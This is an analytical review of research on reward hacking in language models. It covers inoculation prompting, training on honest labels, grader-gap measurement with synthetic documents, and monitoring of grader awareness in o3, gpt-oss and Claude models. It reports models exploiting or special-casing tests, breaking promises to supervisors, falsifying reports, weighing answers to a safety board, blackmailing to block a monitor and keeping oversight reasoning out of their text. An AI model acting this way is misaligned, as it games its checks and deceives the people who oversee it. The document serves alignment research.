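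The account does not explain everything. In the Python task, none of the prompts made the original Qwen 2 model exploit any tests, so by the formula they should have made no difference, yet they worked. Wichers and colleagues note that this model had not been trained to follow instructions, so it may have learned to connect the prompt with the exploits during fine-tuning. Small changes in wording can also matter a great deal. In the divisor task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave" worked far worse.

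### Exploits in real training environments

Both groups tested only supervised fine-tuning. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied reinforcement learning, using coding environments from the company's production training. Models that learned to exploit these environments then misbehaved on unrelated tasks. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting substantially reduced this misalignment.

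The reduction fits the earlier comparison of the four coding agents, where faulty tests put the intent-aligned agent at a disadvantage. If the prompt permits exploits, using one no longer goes against the developers' intentions, so the intent-aligned agent can earn full reward without changing its aims. Højmark and colleagues likewise describe inoculation as reducing the gap between what developers intend and what the grader rewards. But closing the gap does not give the intent-aligned agent an advantage over a reward-seeker.

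Researchers outside Anthropic have since looked for the same broad misalignment, with mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, found some of it and reported it in their post *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a contrary result. In that study, the model learned context-dependent exploits and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become broadly misaligned. Outside its training tasks, it did little more than seek success where it was easy to get.

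MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning but also fine-tuned on synthetic documents, which are texts that researchers write in the style of ordinary pretraining data to give a model particular information. The contrary experiment used reinforcement learning alone. The documents may not explain the disagreement, because the two studies also differ in other ways, including the models. If the contrary result holds up, a model can learn to exploit a grader without becoming generally malicious, and the resulting policy may be closer to the reward-seeker or to the agent with a collection of habits.

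### Correct answers with suspicious reasoning

Inoculation leaves bad answers in the training data and changes the prompt so that they do less harm. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) did roughly the reverse. They trained a model only on honest answers, and it still learned to exploit tests more often.

They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a solution could pass them all only by treating the wrong case specially. The procedure had four steps:

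1. Ask the model for solutions under a system prompt that tells it to pass the tests even if it has to special-case them. It did so 28% of the time.
2. Sample ten solutions to each problem, select honest ones, remove any exploits that remain, and check the result by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. Replace the system prompt with a neutral one and fine-tune the model on the examples.
4. Test it on new problems of the same kind.

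After this training, the model exploited tests significantly more often. When the researchers instead left the original prompt in the training data, the exploit rate fell, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

The difference came at least partly from the model's written reasoning. The model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning texts, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one of them was wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to return the largest of three numbers. The model wrote that it would return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but then wrote a function that correctly returned the largest. A grader that looked only at the code would have given this answer full marks.

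The calculation about surprise also helps explain this result. GPT-4o-mini would often have written honest code under a neutral prompt, so imitating such code changed it little. It would less often have reasoned at length about how to satisfy a wrong test, so imitating that reasoning changed it more. A reader of the post proposed much the same explanation, adding that a model tends to keep its answer consistent with its reasoning. This explanation also fits what happened when the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples. The exploit rate rose for GPT-4o but fell for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often exploited tests before training, so honest code was more of a change for them. For every model, the neutral prompt led to more exploits than the original one.

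These transfers are also evidence against another explanation, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from hidden patterns in text written by another model with the same origin. Azarbal and colleagues think subliminal learning may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini but cannot explain all of it.

They also report that the model trained on honest solutions exploited tests nearly as often as one trained only on exploits. This is less striking because the second model saw the prompt asking for exploits throughout its training, which in effect inoculated it.

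The experiment covers only one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Nobody trained a model on the honest code with the reasoning removed, which would show whether the reasoning caused the effect. Azarbal and colleagues also say that this mechanism almost certainly does not explain why today's leading models exploit graders. Ordinary training does not involve asking for exploits and then deleting the request. Even so, the model became worse after training on examples that a perfect outcome grader would all have accepted.

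### When the unwanted behaviour comes back

A model that behaves well with a neutral prompt may still misbehave with other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues tested models that had passed the usual checks for emergent misalignment by adding cues from the models' training data to the test prompts.

| Training | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers | below 0.4% | 25.0% when the answer had to be a Python string |
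| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% when the question was presented as class material |

The dataset in the second row had seemed to show that a legitimate purpose prevents emergent misalignment. The result depended on the model, because GPT-4o trained on the same data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the teaching cue.

Inoculated models behaved similarly. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that leads it to adopt Adolf Hitler's persona when a question contains a certain formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler as its name in 31% of tests. The researchers inoculated ten copies with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of the ten then gave Hitler as their name in at most 1% of tests. When the inoculation prompt was restored, the rate among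 the successfully inoculated copies was close to 100%.

The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. A model that had simply learned to follow the instruction would not have adopted the persona. Some copies therefore seem to have tied the behaviour to how the prompt looks rather than what it means. Tan and colleagues had similarly found that "You write secure code" drew out misalignment in models inoculated on insecure code.

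If every example in an inoculated dataset carries the same request, the data fit at least three rules: misbehave when asked, misbehave when the prompt looks like this, and always misbehave. The data alone can't determine which rule a model learns. A test with no prompt can rule out only the last one. Which of the other two the model learns depends on inductive bias and can vary by chance. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies trained on the same data never gave Hitler as their name, while others did so up to 90% of the time, though they differed only in random seed. A different inoculation prompt produced much cleaner results, and only prompts very close to it revived the Hitler persona.

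According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts revive a behaviour most strongly when they put the network in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produces. This similarity predicts a prompt's effect better than similarity of wording does. Developers could perhaps use it to search for dangerous prompts, but they would need to know which behaviour they were looking for.

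In reinforcement learning, unlike in most of these experiments, the model learns from its own attempts, usually including its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by training GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions. Some copies learned from answers GPT-4.1 had written under the inoculation prompt, and others from another model's answers. When tested with that prompt, the first group gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, and the second group 21.6%. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers also removed the effect of similar and opposite prompts. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem without eliminating it.

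Dubiński and colleagues still consider inoculation potentially useful, because it often lowers the rate of misbehaviour even when a cue is present.

### Whether these experiments change motives

None of these experiments separates a change of motive from a change in what the model learned to do. An inoculated model sees different prompts, so its training covers different situations. The model in the perfect-labels study also imitated different behaviour, because its examples included the exploit-minded reasoning. A habit triggered by certain prompts could explain many of the results as well as a new motive could.

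The behavioural definition of motivation partly avoids this problem, since it counts any lasting difference in how a model would act. But whether a model acts from habit or from an aim still matters for predicting what it will do. A model that exploits tests because it believes the developers allow it should stop when it learns that they don't, while one that exploits them whenever it sees a familiar phrase may carry on. The opposite prompts are the most useful evidence on this point so far, and they count against the more favourable reading of inoculation for at least some models.

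A cleaner experiment would start with two models that differ only in their aims, train both on identical prompts, reasoning and answers, and then test them in situations where those aims call for different actions. It is hard to give the models different aims without also changing their habits.

### Steering which motivations training explores

Based on these results, some AI safety researchers make the broader proposal that developers deliberately steer which reasons a model acts on during reinforcement learning. They could do this by prompting the model towards good reasons, discarding runs that show bad ones, or giving it a way to report a faulty task. A model tries out different actions during training, and it can also try the same action for different reasons. Companies have a strong incentive to steer which actions it tries, since a better search makes training more efficient, but they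 have less incentive to steer its reasons.

The argument for this approach is that many motivations lead to the same high-reward action, so developers can favour one of them without giving up any reward, and the reward then creates little or no pressure against their choice. If developers instead block a high-reward action, training keeps pushing the model towards ways around the block, which may include deception. In the gate model, favouring one motivation amounts to setting the starting odds between two motivations with equal returns.

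The argument is weaker where the grader is faulty, because a motivation that rules out exploits then earns less reward. It also assumes that developers can influence the motivation that produces the behaviour, but they may only influence what the model writes about itself. For example, a model could learn to describe every exploit as an attempt to help. Discarding bad runs can also fail. Azarbal and colleagues discarded every exploit, but training on the remaining examples still taught the model to exploit tests. And if a model understands its training well enough, it might steer the search by choosing high-reward actions that come with reasons it prefers.

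### The spillway proposal

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* assumes that some training environments will reward exploits whatever developers do. The "spillway," named after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam, is a fairly harmless motivation that developers would give the model before reinforcement learning begins. When the model then exploits a grader, training is meant to strengthen this motivation instead of a more dangerous one.

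The suggested motivation is a desire to score well on the current task, by whatever criteria the developers describe. In this report's terms, developers would deliberately create a limited kind of reward-seeker, one that cares only about the current episode, believes what developers tell it about scoring, and is easy to satisfy. During deployment, developers would tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. Its desire for a high score would then give it no reason to prefer one action over another, so its other motivations would determine how it acts.

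Suppose the model ranks actions by U = S + εV, where S is the score it expects, V is how well the action serves the user, and ε is a small number, say 0.1. In training, an exploit has S = 1 and V = 0, and an honest failure has S = 0 and V = 1, so the exploit wins by 1 to 0.1. If the model is promised a score of 1 for either action, the honest failure wins by 1.1 to 1. It wins for any ε above zero, but if training has driven ε to zero, the model is indifferent. Redwood Research identifies the possibility that ε is zero as an important uncertainty, because a desire for high scores is enough by itself to earn full reward, so it may displace the good motivations entirely.

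Redwood Research offers the idea as a second layer of defence alongside inoculation, which it considers too unreliable to use alone. It notes that the models MacDiarmid and colleagues inoculated still became somewhat misaligned and still exploited graders after training. It also suggests that inoculation might wear off because the prompt always recommends exploits, so a model that ignores the prompt and always exploits earns the same reward with less computation. Wichers and colleagues saw signs that inoculation weakens with longer training in preliminary experiments on two of their tasks, although they were not using reinforcement learning.

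The spillway could also make matters worse by leading the model to exploit graders earlier and more often. The model might tie the skills it learns to pursuing scores and stop trying hard once its score is guaranteed. Explaining the plan to the model would make it more aware of being in training, which could help a training-gamer. Promising a maximum score would do nothing about exploits that have become automatic habits, since these do not depend on wanting a score.

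Redwood Research has announced experiments but has not reported results with the proposal. It suggests several ways to instill the motivation, including changes to pretraining, fine-tuning on examples of the desired reasoning, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The evidence for the last method is discouraging because, according to *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), such fine-tuning does not inoculate a model against emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

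## Experiments that change what a model believes about its grader

Synthetic documents failed as an inoculation, but they do change what a model reports believing, and often how it acts. Researchers can therefore use them to distinguish an intent-aligned model from a reward-seeker that acts the same way in training. If a model came to believe that its grader rewards behavior its developers don't want, its next choice would show whether it follows the developers or the grader.

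In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published a measure of how much a model's behaviour changes when researchers change its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

### Why not read the reasoning or use the prompt

The simplest way to look for reward-seeking is to read the model's written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues did this with two checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, the checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so they took at least some of those actions without writing about the grader. Long reasoning also tends to cover several considerations, which makes it hard to tell which one led to the action.

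An easier alternative is to state in the prompt that the grader prefers one coding style and the users prefer another, then swap the preferences and see whether the code changes. This worked when the researchers had instructed the model to please a particular party, but it did not rank the o3 checkpoints consistently. The earlier checkpoint often seemed more reward-seeking than the later one, and the size of the effect depended on which part of the prompt held the statement. The later checkpoint was also worse at following instructions, which would weaken its response to any prompt.

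The prompt method is fragile, as results from GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, show. With the conflict stated in the user's message, the model favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. After the researchers added a short label hinting at a hidden purpose, it went against the grader by 9 and 5 points. Some transcripts include speculation by the model that the stated preference might be a trap.

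### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To avoid this, Højmark and colleagues change the belief by fine-tuning on synthetic documents and leave the test prompt ordinary. Changing a single belief was not enough. In an early trial, they took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that EU law requires list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with EU law, and used comprehensions. Because of this effect, which they call belief transfer, behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the measurement could not identify the party the model served.

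The final method, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, sets two parties against each other. The grader's opponent can be the users, OpenAI's leadership (standing for the developer) or a fictional EU regulation, which serves as a control. They disagree about one of three harmless style choices: comprehensions or ordinary loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether code should catch errors or stop when one occurs. For comprehensions, the procedure is:

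1. Write a description of a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions, and another in which the opposing party prefers loops.
2. Have a language model expand each description into about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, internal memos and news articles.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on both sets of documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

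The documents describe only what the parties reward or prefer. If they also described AI systems adopting a style, a model could imitate those systems.

Let f be the style, G the grader and D the opposing party. The result is

grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D prefers the opposite − rate of f when G prefers the opposite and D prefers f.

Suppose four models with the motivations from the coding example all use comprehensions 60% of the time before fine-tuning, and the opposing party is the developer. With invented but plausible rates, the method would give:

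| Agent | Copy 1: grader prefers comprehensions, developer prefers loops | Copy 2: the reverse | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-aligned | 20% | 90% | −70 points |
| Reward-seeker | 90% | 20% | +70 points |
| Training-gamer | 90% | 20% | +70 points |
| Proxy-pursuer with fixed habits | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The subtraction removes the model's baseline tendency to use comprehensions. A gap of zero is hard to interpret, though, because it could also mean that the model gives both parties equal weight or that it did not recall the documents.

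Højmark and colleagues average over styles in log-odds instead of percentages, because a rate near 0% or 100% can't get much closer to that limit. A rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41 in log-odds, while a rise from 98% to 99% is 0.70.

### Models with a known disposition

To check the method, the researchers made three models with known loyalties from gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. For each one, they told gpt-oss-120b to serve one party in tasks where the parties wanted different things, kept the runs in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning to remove the instruction, and fine-tuned it on the edited runs.

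On short Python tasks, each model favoured the party it had learned to serve in every comparison. The grader-pleasing model favoured the grader over the users by 81 points on comprehensions. On three further sets of coding tasks, the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models again behaved as expected, but the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader on all three.

Højmark and colleagues attribute the failure to the user-pleasing model's training rather than to the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, so the training had more to overcome, and the user-pleasing model was the least consistent of the three when asked directly whom it served. It did move towards the users on all four sets of tasks compared with the original. Their explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the failure. The safer conclusion is that a single model's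 gap can mislead, and that changes between versions of the same model are more informative because any bias in the documents, such as more believable ones about the grader, would affect both versions.

Redwood Research supplied a more independent test. It had trained two models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and both had learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues had no part in that training. They measured the gap on comprehensions, averaged over the grader's three opponents:

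| Model | Original | After training that rewarded exploits |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | 2 points | 15 points |

This result fits Redwood Research's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b took to reward-seeking more strongly than Kimi K2.5. It also helps to separate reward-seekers from proxy-pursuers. The documents never mentioned editing tests, and a model that had only a habit of editing tests would have no reason to write its loops differently to suit a grader's preferences.

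Fine-tuning on the documents could have erased what the models had learned, so the researchers gave them tasks that included an impossible test. The exploit-trained gpt-oss-120b still got that test to pass 39% of the time, against 16% for the original model. But it edited the test file in only 2% of runs, no more than the original did, and in the other passing runs it wrote special cases into its solution. The documents may therefore have weakened the specific habit that the exploit training had taught.

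### Four checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 models from each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. Each model worked through 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten sets placed the code in a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

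Averaged over all 14, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against every opponent. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed much less. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap in the grader's favour grew, for the average and for the four sets of tasks without the added conflicts.

| Tasks | Against users | Against leadership | Against EU law |
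|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tasks that involve a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Tasks that involve an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Agentic programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The trend is clear on average but weakest on the agentic exercises, which resemble a coding agent's everyday work more than the short tasks do. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. One possibility they raise is that models recall the documents less often in some environments.

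The probabilities also account only for chance variation between test runs. The researchers fine-tuned each model once, and a different sample of documents might have given a somewhat different result. In a check on a smaller model, five repeats gave comprehension rates between 82% and 86%, a narrow range compared with typical gaps. But any two repeats shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger.

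### Breaking a promise

It is harmless for a model to choose quotation marks to suit its grader. To see whether sensitivity to the grader also affects honesty, the researchers wrote new documents about tasks that an agent can finish only by secretly violating a constraint. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader and the leadership swap preferences.

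They tested the models on a programming task that requires a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary rights, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. It can then keep the promise and fail, or break it and finish. With about 300 runs per condition, the models broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Grader gap | Gap in log-odds |
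|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint followed the grader over the leadership. It usually lied when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task, and usually kept its word when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty, even though the leadership then wanted the task finished. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

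Before fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87%, so the belief that the grader rewards completion barely changed its behaviour, while the opposite belief changed it a great deal. We would expect this if the model had already assumed that completion was what counted. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about promises and honesty made any model more honest, regardless of who the documents said valued honesty. The early checkpoint's low rates after fine-tuning therefore don't show that it was honest before.

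In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then considered whether the grader would accept an honest report that the task was impossible, decided that the unit tests would fail, and made the promise intending to break it. The researchers label their published transcripts as cherry-picked, so these examples show that such reasoning occurs but not how often, and the evidence for the effect is the difference in rates.

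### Other explanations for the growing gap

The gap on coding style might have grown because the model remembered more of the documents, even if it became no more reward-seeking. Later checkpoints mention the documents' content more often while they work. Among the runs with the longest reasoning on the ten added sets of tasks, the share that did so rose from about 1% at the earliest checkpoint to 11% at the latest. These mentions are almost always of the grader's preference.

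Højmark and colleagues reply that all four checkpoints answered direct questions about the documents about equally well. They also repeated the analysis using only runs whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still grew against every opponent, with a probability of at least 0.997. This control is weak because it kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's runs on any of the ten added sets, and it selected runs in which the model was already considering the preferences. It is also unclear what a perfect control would be, since thinking of the grader without a cue may be part of what makes a model a reward-seeker.

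The contrast can rule out belief transfer only if the model remembers both preferences. In another published transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but not that the leadership liked double ones. An intent-aligned model in that position might reasonably treat the grader's taste as the best evidence of what anyone wanted. Incomplete recall could explain part of the gap on style, since the models hardly ever mentioned the other parties while coding. It is a less convincing explanation for the broken promises, because a model that remembered only the grader's preference would still know that it was deceiving its supervisor.

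Other checks came out in the method's favour:

- The gap grew when the researchers compared runs with reasoning of similar length, and when they measured it in percentage points instead of log-odds.
- The late checkpoint rated the documents as slightly less realistic than the early one did, by 0.2 to 0.9 points on a 20-point scale. The drop was similar for all four parties, so it would not favour the grader. The researchers consider this weak evidence, because what a model says about a document's realism may not match how far it absorbed the content.
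- They scanned about 80,000 runs for signs that a model suspected the implanted information was fake. After reviewing the flagged runs by hand, they found one, from a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit tests.

The scan could find only doubts that a model wrote down. Højmark and colleagues are uncertain whether the method will keep working on more capable models, which might notice that someone has altered their beliefs. Developers could make the method fail sooner by training directly against the measurement. A model penalised for a large grader gap could learn to distrust documents about graders, much as training against Redwood Research's honest test might teach a reward-seeker to distrust the developers' offers.

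One largely untested objection is that the word "grader" may be closer in meaning to programming than "OpenAI leadership" is, so a model that improved as a programmer might think of the grader's preference more readily. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected with code, but have not yet done so. They argue that the rise on tasks built around moral conflicts makes this explanation less likely.

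### How deep the implanted beliefs go

The measurement draws conclusions about the original model from tests on a fine-tuned one, so it also assumes that the documents change only the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the two models on unrelated tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* gives some reason to doubt the assumption. It trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then defended that view in debates and approved of its own exploits. But even before any reinforcement learning, it had also become more willing to blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system.

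When the model then learned to exploit tests through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. In a separate experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did work as intended, and models that learned to exploit tests took on those views. The researchers conclude that synthetic documents can create new associations fairly predictably but do not easily override existing ones.

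By that standard, the style results are better supported than the honesty results. A model has no earlier opinion about whether a fictional grader likes single quotation marks, but it may well have one about whether OpenAI's leadership wants tasks finished at any cost, so documents claiming this may instill the belief less firmly. The comparison is limited because *Shallow Beliefs* measured how a belief affected later training, whereas Højmark and colleagues tested their models immediately after the documents.

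### How far the results reach

The rising trend comes from a single training run of one model family. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87% figure does not describe the o3 that the public used. Safety training might strengthen a model's attachment to its developers' wishes, or it might teach the model more about graders, because safety training uses graders too. The published gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader even before further training, so the tendency isn't confined to unfinished models. The original Kimi K2.5 showed almost no gap, but the documents were about OpenAI, and a model from another company may see no reason to follow OpenAI's leadership or graders.

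Most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues also describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, so a model may follow its grader when it codes and largely ignore it in conversation. They revised the documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. On a new model, a small gap could therefore mean either that the grader has little influence on the model or that the recipe doesn't suit it.

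### Reward-seekers and training-gamers give the same result

The reward-seeker and the training-gamer in the table of four agents have the same gap, because each changes its style when its belief about the grader changes. Højmark and colleagues accept this because their definition of reward-seeking covers both.

A different pair of beliefs could in principle distinguish a reward-seeker from a training-gamer. One copy of the model would learn that developers modify it when it scores low, and the other that its scores have no effect on what happens to it. In both copies, the grader's preference would conflict with the developers'. A reward-seeker should follow the grader in both, whereas a training-gamer concerned about modification should lose interest in the grader's preference in the second. The researchers think their method could measure other dispositions but have not reported an experiment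 of this kind. Such an experiment would be harder because a training-gamer has a strong reason to doubt any information suggesting that it is safe to stop pretending.

### Alignment training for a model that knows its grader

Højmark and colleagues expect alignment training to generalise less well when it changes only a model's beliefs about its grader. As preliminary support, they cite *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), which found that its alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. As they describe it, this finding is a correlation, and greater awareness could accompany other differences that also affect generalisation, such as greater capability.

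Developers could test this more directly by measuring the grader gap before and after alignment training. If the bad behaviour disappeared but the gap stayed just as large, the training would probably have taught the model what its grader rewards without making it care any less about the grader.

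## Evidence from the training and testing of frontier models

Researchers have measured the grader gap in only a few models, because each measurement requires fine-tuning many copies of the model. For most frontier models, the most capable ones available, the evidence about motives comes from developers and evaluators reading the models' written reasoning, monitoring their internal activations and investigating incidents. A pass-or-fail reward depends on none of this, so these observations can sometimes distinguish policies that earn the same reward.

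### Models that write about their grader

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines what OpenAI's o3 wrote during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The paper uses "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. The word comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using outside knowledge to choose their characters' actions. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, and it can be wrong about what the grader rewards.

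In one test, the model privately fills in a survey about upgrades it might receive. It must then give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which will deny the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. In one transcript, o3 considers giving the board different answers, then considers whether a "hidden evaluation" will compare the two sets.

During training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on alignment tasks. On capability tests this share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. In one test metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also began to search its environment for a grader it assumed was there.

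These rates may be too low, because metagaming can be hard to recognise. Late in training, o3 often used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever was checking its work, and the researchers noticed this only after extensive manual reading. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical essay, re-examines the published examples and disputes the researchers' interpretation of the transcripts.

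More reasoning about reward did not reliably change what the model did. In the survey test, o3 considered an increasingly wide range of ideas about what earned reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that the reason for a misaligned action can't be read directly from the model's reasoning. A comment on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes o3 persuading itself that a misaligned action was what the developers really wanted. The reasoning of a model that does this resembles the intent-aligned agent's, even though the model acts like the reward-seeker.

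### What a mention of reward can mean

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in December 2025 that when a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", there are at least four possible explanations for the remark.

| Explanation | What lies behind the remark | Closest of the four coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Loose language | "reward" is shorthand for doing well | intent-aligned |
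| Pattern-matching | the model has read that AIs reason about reward | any of them |
| Instrumental reasoning | reward helps the model achieve something else | training-gamer |
| Terminal valuation | the model wants reward itself | reward-seeker |

Turner distinguishes specification gaming, such as hard-coding the answers to tests, from reward optimisation, in which a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He thinks nearly everything that developers call reward hacking is specification gaming. His main evidence is an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, which Claude did in 8 of 33,000 trials. He acknowledges that the experiment covers only tampering with the reward function, and that a system could also choose ordinary actions because they maximise reward. He knows of no reliable test for that.

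Turner would call a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. This test would identify a model that only talks loosely about reward, but it would not distinguish the reward-seeker from the training-gamer, since both could have a reason to take the reward.

He considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, when he argued that a system would learn about reward too late in training for reward to become its main goal. He had not realised that language models know the concept beforehand. He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimiser unless developers set out to make one.

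One reply to Turner is that some transcripts do much more than mention reward. In the survey test, o3 set out to give the board the answer that would "maximize final reward", then wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation." That sentence is hard to dismiss as loose language, because it places the grade above other considerations, including honesty towards the board. But a training-gamer, or a model imitating stories about AIs, could write the same sentence.

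Another result is some evidence against imitation. In one version of a test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told o3 that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In another, they told it that scoring below the threshold would do so. Over training, o3's reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform. If o3 had been repeating a stereotype about AIs, we might expect an increase in both versions. This result doesn't show whether the model valued deployment, high scores or something else.

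### Awareness that stays out of the text

The effects of safety training varied widely between tests. In a test where the model is under pressure to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in capabilities training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming changed little, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

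Schoen and Nitishinskaya offer two explanations for the apparent success of the log test. The model may have learned to act well for the right reasons, or it may have learned to leave its reasoning about oversight out of the text. They say they are still working on a way to tell these apart. The same doubt applies to newer models. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol remarking on alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may mention them less often.

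The effect of safety training may also be temporary. In a post quoted in the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, OpenAI reported that reasoning about the reward process increased again when safety-trained models received more capabilities training. OpenAI had not investigated this in depth.

Researchers can check for reasoning that a model doesn't write down by searching its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for patterns that go along with an idea such as "I am being graded". Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports that activations showed awareness of being graded in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, even when neither the prompt nor the response mentioned grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls the evidence of this unwritten awareness preliminary, and reports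 that the model's tendency to reason about grading appeared to have "only modest behavioral effects".

The model may have been aware of its grader more or less often than the 5% figure suggests. If the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only half of the real cases, the true share would be 10%. If it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary episodes, there might be no real cases.

Even a perfect monitor would detect only that the model was representing the grader, not what the model was trying to achieve. The intent-aligned agent could trigger the monitor because it may know that someone will grade its work. A proxy-pursuer that skips difficult tests out of habit might never trigger it, because the habit doesn't require representing a grader.

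Anthropic went further with its next model, which it released in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that grader awareness increased during training, varied between types of coding environment and was lower in deployment. To test whether the awareness affected behaviour, the researchers used steering, which means altering the activations to weaken a concept. Steering against grader awareness changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding environments, so the awareness had some influence on what the model wrote, which the monitor alone could not establish. But a change in how a model presents its work is compatible with any of the motives, since an honest worker may also explain things differently to an examiner.

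Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises the card, reports a rate of about 24% for hidden grader awareness in coding environments where the risk of exploiting the grader was high, with 6% actively exploitative. Comparing the 24% with the 5% for Opus 4.8 can't show a trend, because the 24% comes from environments selected for their risk. The 6% is more informative about motives, because it reflects how the model was trying to use its knowledge of the grader.

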